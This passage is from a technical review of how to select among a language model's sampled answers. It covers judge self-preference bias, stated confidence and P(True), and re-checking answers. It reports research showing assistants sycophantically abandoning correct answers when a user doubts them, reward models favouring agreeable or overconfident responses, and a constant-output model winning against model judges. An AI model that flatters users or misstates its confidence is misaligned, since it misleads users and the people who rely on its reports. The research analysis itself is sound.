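*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a similar effect of names. In one set of results, judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 under a "self" label and 4.60 under an "other" label. Text by other models scored 5.09 and 4.52 under the same labels. The label changed the average score by almost 0.6, and the true author changed it by less than 0.1.

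Wataoka and colleagues suggest instead that judges favor text with low perplexity, and that a model's own text has low perplexity by its own probabilities. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each response. Four of six open models favored the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges treated their own text and other models' text alike. The test left out GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because its developer does not release the necessary probabilities.

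Later tests suggest that perplexity is only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with others' outputs of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when the judge favors its own. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. It was 1.88 when the judges correctly identified programming answers as their own.

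### One model's samples and several models' samples

The cause matters because these experiments compare different models' text, while best-of-n selection usually compares samples from a single policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues write a judge's score for a response r as

S(r) ≈ Q(r) + b(r),

where Q is quality and b is bias. If b is a fixed bonus for the judge's own text, every sample from the policy gets the same bonus, and it cancels when the selector compares them. If b depends on perplexity, it differs between samples and can change the ranking.

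Suppose the judge wrote responses 1 and 2, and another model wrote response 3. The first set of scores includes a bonus of 0.5 for the judge's own text, and the second includes the average log-probability that the judge assigns to the response.

| Response | Quality | Average log-probability | Score with own-text bonus | Score with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (judge's own) | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
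| 2 (judge's own) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 (other model) | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

When the pool contains only the judge's own responses, the bonus does no harm, because response 1 is the better of the two and wins. Once response 3 is added, the judge selects the wrong response, because response 3 is the best of the three but scores lowest. Familiarity alone would select the wrong response in either pool.

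A judge influenced by familiarity therefore selects partly by average log-probability and shares that signal's bias toward repetition and longer text. How strong this effect is among one policy's samples is uncertain. Wataoka and colleagues measured it between models, whose outputs probably differ more in perplexity than samples from one tuned policy do. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed differences in writing style between the judges' texts and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's severity.

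The bias from self-recognition may not cancel completely either. The judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* recognized only some of their own outputs, and their bias was stronger for those. If the same holds within a pool, and typical samples are easier to recognize, a typical sample will beat an unusual one of equal quality. A tester with access to token probabilities can check whether the judge's scores correlate with average log-probability among responses to the same prompt, and whether outside ratings show the same correlation.

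When the pool mixes responses from several models, a judge's bias for or against its own responses directly affects which ones it keeps. LongCat would tend to discard equally good responses from other models, which defeats the purpose of sampling from several models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would tend to discard its own. Excluding the judge's own responses does not fully solve this, because judges can also favor models from their own family, according to studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

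### Questions the judge cannot answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a model was right to prefer its own response. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own responses against those of seven others on maths, general knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two responses was correct, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right 97% of the time when it chose its own.

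When its own response was wrong and the other was correct, the same judge chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on general knowledge. Weaker models did this less often, although they gave more wrong responses. These figures cover only questions that the model answered wrongly, which are the hard ones for it, so low accuracy in judging them is unsurprising.

Chen, Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each judge had only one response of its own to each question. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a judge favored its response because it had written it or because it preferred that answer. If it preferred the answer, it would also favor it over a correct answer from another of its own samples. A tester can check this by taking questions on which the most common answer is wrong and at least one sample is right, and counting how often the judge picks a right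 one. Selection could also help most on these questions, because a majority vote always gets them wrong and any success is a gain over self-consistency.

### Length, style and constant answers

Model judges appear to share several faults with reward models. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges favored sycophantic responses much more often than people did. According to earlier studies summarized in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges rate longer responses higher regardless of quality and reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. This summary is second-hand and doesn't compare judges with reward models, some of which now penalize length.

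An example from Wataoka and colleagues shows how style can decide a choice. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects, then gave a list. GPT-3.5 gave a list at once. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. If GPT-4 were choosing among its own samples and only some opened with the disclaimer, the same preference would lead it to select one that did.

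Chen, Wei and colleagues cite a more extreme failure, in which a "null" model that gave the same output to every prompt achieved top win rates with model judges. Ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce such an output, so best-of-n selection from a fixed policy has some protection that a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would lack.

The padding test proposed for self-certainty works here too. The judge compares each padded response with its original in both orders and should not prefer the padded one.

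### Rating its own revisions

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticizes it, rewrites it and repeats, keeping the last version or the one it scored highest. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Pride and Prejudice* that this loop amplifies a model's bias toward its own text. Wataoka and colleagues point out that studies which score one text at a time, including *Pride and Prejudice*, often cover specific tasks such as translation and rely on metrics such as BLEURT that compare the text with a reference. A revision that improves on the reference's wording could lose points on such a metric and make the model look more biased than it is.

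Some amplification would occur even if the model had no special preference for its own text. Suppose the model's score for each draft is the draft's quality plus an independent error, both are standard normal, and the drafts are unrelated. After three revisions, the highest-scoring of the four drafts has an expected score 1.46 above average, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. After 15 revisions, both parts are 1.25, so the text is better but the model also overrates it by more.

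Real revisions are probably worse in this respect, because the model writes each one to answer its own criticism. If it overrates caveats, it will criticize a response for having too few, add more and then score the result higher. Best-of-n selection can make a response at most n times as likely, but a chain of revisions has no such limit. The test is the same as for any other signal, except that the tester checks the independent measure after each round of revision instead of at each n, and stops revising when the measure stops rising.

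### What the remedies removed

Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to remove stylistic clues by having a third model rewrite both responses in the same style before the judge saw them. The bias, measured against the outside models' verdict, fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without post-training, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They infer that content also contributes. They checked that rewriting preserved meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, a method that could miss a changed number or a dropped "not".

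Training two models on the same conversations also reduced the bias, to 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives two pairs of starting figures under the same model names, 10.5 and 2.1 in one sentence and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first pair probably belongs to the models before post-training. Training on the same conversations makes the two models' text harder to tell apart but does not make either a better judge, and any bias in those conversations would affect both.

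Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to compare two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five verdicts to keep one stylistic clue from deciding the whole comparison. Across four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three averaged a fall of less than 20%. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better responses.

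Having the judge reason before its verdict gave mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers on maths and general knowledge, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' test on open-ended prompts, the bias was sometimes slightly higher when the judge explained itself first. Working through a maths problem can expose an error in the judge's own answer, but there is no equivalent check on a preference for a certain kind of prose.

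*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that revealing the writers' identities reduced the judge's bias by only about 8%, and that removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias. The experiments with false labels show that the writers' names can still shift scores, so there is no reason to include names in the prompt.

Wataoka and colleagues propose a panel of different models, with less weight for any model that finds a response unusually familiar, but they did not test it. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a panel of ten judges that ranked ten models, including themselves. The judges' scores for their own responses ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. A small neural network then adjusted each judge's ratings to bring them closer to the panel's average, without human labels. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose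 from 0.651 to 0.812. The plain average of the ten judges' ratings correlated even more closely with human ratings, at 0.89.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the network's information about how closely each candidate resembled the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence that the panel is right. Zhang and colleagues also warn that averaging will not remove a bias most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Ranking ten different models is probably easier than ranking one policy's samples, so a panel's correlation with people may be lower in best-of-n selection. Using a panel of outside models also loses the main advantage of self-judging, which is that it needs no other scorer.

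Calibration against outside labels can correct a shared bias if the labels don't contain the same bias. The type of correction needed depends on which models wrote the responses in the pool. If people's ratings show that a judge overrates its own text by half a point on average, subtracting half a point from its own responses' scores helps when the pool also contains other models' responses, but doesn't change the ranking when the judge wrote them all.

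For a one-model pool, the correction has to depend on features that differ between samples. Suppose that among responses to the same prompt, the judge's score rises by 0.4 for every 100 extra words, while human raters' scores rise by 0.1. The selector can then subtract 0.3 per 100 words from the judge's score, and can correct for average log-probability or the number of list items in the same way. The tester must estimate the correction and test it on different labeled prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length can worsen other faults, so the tester should rerun the test on every feature after the correction.

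## Selecting by the model's stated confidence

A selector can keep the sample with the highest probability of being correct, as estimated by the policy. This is a narrower judgment than grading a response, which covers usefulness, style and accuracy together. There are two ways to obtain the probability, and they fail differently.

### P(True) and verbalized confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer, then put the question and the answer into a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". The model doesn't have to write a number, but the selector needs access to token probabilities.

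Verbalized confidence is ordinary text, so it works with any model. The prompt asks for a number, usually from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, or for a phrase such as "almost certain". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) converted phrases to numbers using a survey that asked 123 people what probability each phrase conveyed. The model can give its confidence with the answer or in a second turn, and it can also list several guesses with a probability for each. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, a 2026 paper, instead prompts models to hedge inside the answer, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. It uses a second model to extract the phrases, so a selector built this way would also need a second model.

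Written confidence scores, like ratings from 1 to 5, produce ties that probabilities avoid. The selector can rank two responses with P(True) values of 0.991 and 0.998, but the same policy would probably write "10" for both.

### Calibration and ordering

Confidence is well calibrated, as noted earlier, if it matches how often the answers are right, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

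ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose ten answers get 90% confidence and seven are right, while ten others get 60% and six are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

AUROC, defined earlier for self-certainty, ignores these gaps and depends only on the order of the confidences.

The table shows five sampled answers to "What is 17 × 24?" The correct answer is 408. The first confidence column gives the starting values, and the other confidence columns change them in three ways. The ECE uses a single bin because there are only five answers.

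| Sample | Answer | Starting confidence | 20 points higher | Always 95% | Always 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 70% | 90% | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | 398 | 65% | 85% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 398 | 35% | 55% | 95% | 40% |
| 4 | 408 | 60% | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| 5 | 398 | 20% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| ECE | | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of selecting 408 | | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

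Adding 20 points to every confidence triples the calibration error, but the selector still keeps sample 1. A policy that always states 95% leaves a five-way tie, so the selector picks at random and is right 40% of the time, the same as with no signal. The last column is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the answers are correct, but it is no more useful for selection. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses randomly between two options and always reports 50%.

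Overconfidence does damage the ordering when it pushes stated confidence to the top of the scale. If two answers start at 85% and 95%, adding 20 points raises both to the 100% maximum, so they can no longer be ranked by confidence.

### Early evidence on P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters on tasks including trivia, arithmetic, school maths and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the models already had much of their ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

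These results pool answers to different questions, so part of the advantage may come from the models recognizing easy questions. The models also judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to the boundary between what it judges right and wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct improved its judgments on short answers, but helped less on maths solutions and code. Because the model can see which answers recur, P(True) probably reflects some of the same information as a vote among the samples, and probably has the same weakness when the most common answer is wrong.

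Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested policies tuned with RLHF. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. Like the rescaling of logits discussed earlier, this leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect selection. For example, a P(True) of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.999 becomes 0.94. The success of such a simple repair is still encouraging, because it suggests that tuning had mostly stretched the scale. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature cannot undo.

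### When stated confidence looked better than probabilities

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They estimated the probability of an answer by its share among ten samples, since many providers do not release token probabilities. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among the samples.

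The table gives their trivia results for the simplest prompt, which asks for one answer and its probability. The ordering score is the accuracy on the questions the model answered most confidently, averaged over every cut-off from a few questions to all of them.

| Model | ECE, share of samples | ECE, stated confidence | Ordering score, share of samples | Ordering score, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
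| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sample shares for all five models, but it ordered the questions better for only two. The ordering score also rises with accuracy, and the sample-share method gives the most common answer among the ten samples, so some of its advantage in ordering may come from voting.

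Asking for four guesses with a probability for each usually improved calibration further. For GPT-3.5 on the science questions, it cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues got the idea from the finding that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. Chain-of-thought reasoning before the answer did not help. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 with one guess and 0.198 with four. Both are lower than the 0.445 from sample shares, but they are still large errors on the kind of question where a policy is likely to repeat the same mistake in most samples.

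### Reward models' taste for confident answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference tuning. The models answered the same commonsense questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The paper shows results for two models, one tuned with reinforcement learning and the other with DPO. Both used a wider range of scores before tuning and mostly gave scores near the top afterwards.

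To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues took a standard set of paired responses, one preferred and one rejected, and appended a confidence score to each. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was a rejected one. When the rejected response had the high confidence score and the preferred response had the low one, the reward models ranked the rejected response higher much more often than before. A DPO-tuned model had the same bias when they used its change in log-probability as the reward.

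Fein and colleagues found that the preference persists in newer reward models. Besides the loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers, all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. They also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label each reward model scored highest matched whether that model was itself correct. The rank correlation between the two was 0.35 for the best model and below 0.1 for two of the five.

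### How that taste reaches the selection signal

Tuning makes the policy more likely to make the statements about itself that the reward model scores higher, and the earlier formula for a tuned policy's probabilities gives the size of the effect. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 more to a response ending in "Confidence: 9" than to the same response ending in "Confidence: 4", and β is 0.1. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of writing 9 rather than 4 by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

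Suppose a policy states its confidence in each of two answers as either 9 or 4. Before tuning, it writes 9 for the first answer 80% of the time and for the second 20% of the time. After tuning, these rates rise to 99.8% and 97%, so the written numbers nearly always tie. The underlying probabilities still rank the first answer higher, so a selector that uses them loses less information than one that uses only the written numbers. This ranking is guaranteed only if the bonus for confidence is the same for both answers, and it can change if the reward model gives a larger bonus to a fluent or long response.

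One of Leng and colleagues' control runs comes close to this extreme. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the ordinary reward model, with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score. When the trained policy answered GSM8K questions without written reasoning, it was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1, which is what we would expect if the policy gave itself 10 out of 10 on every question.

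Some of this overconfidence was there before reinforcement learning. By the same arithmetic, the policy's average confidence on these questions was already about 98% before the run. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no prompts asking for confidence, sometimes improved calibration. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it lowered the ECE from 0.437 to 0.257, because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while confidence stayed near the maximum. How well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.514 before and 0.523 after. The damage was clearest when the reward model scored the confidence statements themselves. On the commonsense questions without written reasoning, the AUROC was 0.589 before training, 0.582 after ordinary training and 0.511 after training with confidence prompts.

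### Ordering the samples of one question

Leng and colleagues' AUROC figures compare answers to different questions, which can make a signal look more useful for selection than it is, as Zhou and colleagues showed for token-level certainty. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, measured how well stated confidence and P(True) rank answers to the same question. They drew 30 responses per question from nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of general reasoning. Within each question, they paired every correct response with every incorrect one and checked whether the correct one had the higher confidence.

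| Source of the confidence | ECE after temperature scaling | Correct response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Average token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated method was the worst at ordering responses, scoring 52.2%, which is hardly better than chance if ties count as half. P(True) ordered them best, as expected from the resolution argument. Tian and colleagues had found P(True) worse than stated confidence for GPT-3.5, but they estimated P(True) by sampling the model's verdicts, which allows only a few possible values.

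To see how much 62.3% helps, suppose a selector draws two samples per question. Both are correct on 40% of questions, both are wrong on 30%, and only one is correct on the other 30%. A random pick is right 55% of the time. Picking by confidence improves this modestly, to 58.7% with P(True) and 56.8% with a stated number from 0 to 100.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore use confidence to weight votes instead of picking a single response. In the example above, a plain vote selects 398 by three to two. Weighting each vote by the sample's starting confidence makes 408 win by 1.30 to 1.20. But if 20 points are added to every confidence, 398 wins by 1.80 to 1.70, even though best-of-n selection would still pick the same response. Their method avoids this by giving a response with confidence c a weight proportional to exp(c/T). Adding the same amount to every confidence then multiplies all the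 weights by the same factor, so the winner doesn't change.

The temperature T sets how much the confidence matters. With T = 0.2 the method selects 408 in this example, and with T = 1 it selects 398. As T grows, the method approaches a plain vote, and as T nears zero, it keeps the single most confident response. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model on a tenth of the labeled questions. With confidence measured by P(True), ten samples matched a plain vote of 18.6 samples on average. With confidence given as a number from 0 to 100, they matched a plain vote of 14.4. The rescaling also magnifies small differences in confidence, which Wang and colleagues' weighted votes could not use.

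Two raters in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study also read 90 responses without knowing the confidence scores. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as a missing calculation, in 67% of the responses whose confidence was low relative to the others and in 33% of those whose confidence was high. The confidence scores therefore seem to reflect something in the reasoning, although the sample is small and covers only three models.

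*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) shows why rating each answer separately can fail. It had models write plausible alternatives to their own answers, and the models gave these alternatives high confidence on average. Since a question usually has only one right answer, many of those ratings must have been too high. Putting the candidates in one prompt makes the conflict between them visible to the model, which may be why asking for several guesses helped the models Tian and colleagues tested.

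### Recent reasoning models

These tests used models older than the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which train on long chains of thought, and the evidence about stated confidence in the newer models is mostly indirect. One study mentioned earlier found that reasoning-trained models became more overconfident the longer they reasoned. If the same is true of their stated confidence, the scores will cluster at the top of the scale and the selector will have to choose between tied responses.

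The order of the prompt may add to the problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues ask for confidence right after the reasoning, which adds only about 20 tokens because the model has already processed the rest. But this means the model rates each answer just after its own argument for it. A tester can ask for confidence again with only the question and the final answer, and compare how well the two sets of scores rank the samples.

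The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested raised stated confidence as a side effect, so confidence needs retesting after every round of tuning, even tuning that did not target it.

The most useful checks on a new policy are the share of tied confidences among samples of the same question and the AUROC within questions. Only questions with both correct and incorrect samples count. A strong policy gets most easy questions right every time, so a tester may need a large or difficult question set to find enough of them.

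### Training for calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues propose changing the reward. In their first method, they fine-tune the reward model on preference pairs with high and low confidence scores attached at random. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the preferred response and low confidence on the rejected one. A variant applies the same idea to DPO.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains the ordinary reward r, and compares it with a running average Δ of past rewards. The policy then receives

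r + 2(r − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where s is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is one point above the average, stating full confidence adds one point and stating none subtracts one. If r is one point below, the signs reverse.

This rewards bluffing less than the ordinary reward does, but it doesn't reward stating a true probability. The adjustment is linear in s, so the policy's best choice is full confidence whenever it expects a reward even slightly above average, and zero otherwise. A policy that fully optimized this reward would report only these two values, which would create many ties. Both methods also teach the policy to predict what the reward model or the annotators prefer, since neither uses correct answers. If the reward model overrates long responses, the trained confidence will tend to be higher for them, and selecting by it brings back the bias that this kind of selection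 is meant to avoid.

Training can improve calibration while making ordering worse. With the first method, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's ECE on science questions, answered without written reasoning, fell from 0.097 to 0.011, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.550 to 0.509. Its accuracy was 89%, so it could achieve that ECE by stating about 89% for every answer. The DPO variant improved both measures on GSM8K with written reasoning, lowering the ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raising the AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718. Training can therefore improve ordering, at least across questions, but the effect varied across datasets.

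Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation, subtracting the direction associated with confidence statements. Subtracting it at full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, that direction apparently carried useful information as well as bias.

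With an answer key, a developer can use a penalty that is lowest on average when the policy states its true chance of being right. One such penalty is the Brier score, (s − c)², where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

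A policy can lower even this penalty substantially without improving selection. Suppose, as in Zhou and colleagues' example, that it gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Stating 0.5 for every answer gives a penalty of 0.25. Stating 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones lowers it to 0.09, but all samples for a given question still have the same confidence. Removing the remaining 0.09 requires telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question. A developer who trains for calibrated confidence and wants to select with it should therefore also track how well it ranks answers within each question, as Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend.

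## Asking the model to re-check its answers before selecting

A selector can also ask the policy to re-check each sampled answer. The prompt can be a neutral request for review, a demand to defend the answer, or an expression of doubt such as "Are you sure?" The selector then either replaces the first answer with the revised one or prefers answers that the policy did not change. Both methods assume that the policy changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

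### The arithmetic of changed answers

Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, and when it re-checks them, it abandons 20% of the correct answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. It loses 14 correct answers and gains 9, so accuracy falls to 65%. This happens even though the policy fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandons correct ones, because it started with more correct answers than wrong ones.

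Write a for the initial accuracy, k for the share of correct answers abandoned and c for the share of wrong answers fixed. Replacing the answers changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). In the example this break-even accuracy is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. At 70% accuracy, c has to be more than 2.3 times k for the re-check to help, and at 90% more than nine times, so a better policy needs a more discerning re-check. If the same rates held in every round, accuracy would fall to 65%, then 62.5%, and settle at 60%.

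Preferring survivors avoids that loss but gains little. If the policy leaves unchanged every wrong answer it doesn't fix, 56 correct and 21 wrong answers survive, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. Survivors are more accurate than the original answers whenever the policy changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones, whatever its initial accuracy. A change is also poor evidence of an error, since 14 of the 23 changed answers were originally correct.

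Suppose a selector has one right and one wrong sample and keeps whichever survives re-checking. The right one alone survives 24% of the time, and the wrong one alone survives 14% of the time. If the selector breaks the remaining ties at random, it picks the right sample 55% of the time. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, P(True) ranked such pairs correctly 62.3% of the time. The 55% may be optimistic, because the survival rates are averages over questions. If the policy keeps its answers to easy questions and often changes them on hard ones, survival mostly identifies the easy questions, as self-certainty did in Zhou and colleagues' analysis.

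### How assistants responded to "Are you sure?"

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta questions from MMLU, MATH, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA. They followed each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the assistant reply, and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%. Changes from right to wrong were more likely than the reverse. Claude 1.3 had the largest drop in accuracy, 27% on average across the question sets. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologized and switched to India.

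The assistants' stated confidence gave little indication of whether they would change their answers when challenged. GPT-4's confidence averaged 98.9% both before and after the challenge, and the results were similar when Sharma and colleagues counted only answers with at least 95% confidence.

All five assistants had gone through preference tuning, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, had GPT-4 label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

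The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave similarly mixed results. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. It scored that response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's error above the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time.

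Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n selection with up to 32 samples reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but selection with a copy of the reward model prompted to value truthfulness left less. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy was already present when it began, so the reward model cannot be the only cause. None of these tests used the "Are you sure?" challenge, so the link between preference data and abandoned answers is a plausible inference. If it holds, a selector that questions an answer in the user's turn sends the kind of message that tuning taught the policy to agree with.

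### Reviewing without a doubting user

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested re-checking without a user who expressed doubt. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, then had it review and answer once more.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
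|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told them to find problems with the answer, which presumes that there are some. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 a neutral prompt, which told them to assume the answer could be correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo's final accuracy was 1.5 points lower, which is three questions out of 200 and may be noise. Llama 2 still lost more than 25 points, so neutral wording does not prevent large losses in a model that is poor at judging its own reasoning.

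Some reviews did find real errors. In one problem, a quarter of 16 invited guests would not come to a party, and GPT-3.5 applied that reduction twice when counting gift bags. On review, it removed the extra reduction and reached the right total. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the re-checking as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%, meaning it fixed about 35% of its wrong answers. Without the key, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones.

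Using the answer key also makes the model seem better at fixing its mistakes on multiple-choice questions than it is. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA under this procedure, but those questions have five options, so two different random guesses among the other four would fix half.

Reviews can also seem to help because the review prompt contains instructions missing from the original prompt. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model was asked to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, and self-correction raised the share it used from 44% to 67%. The original prompt had not clearly asked the model to use every concept. When Huang and colleagues added that request, the first attempt used 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered the share to 75.1%.

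### Room to reason

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the length allowed for the reply can determine whether a challenge helps or harms. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and used the same challenge as Sharma and colleagues. The model then wrote a reply of limited length and gave its final answer. The table shows selected results, with the break-even accuracy calculated from the two rates.

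| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
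| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

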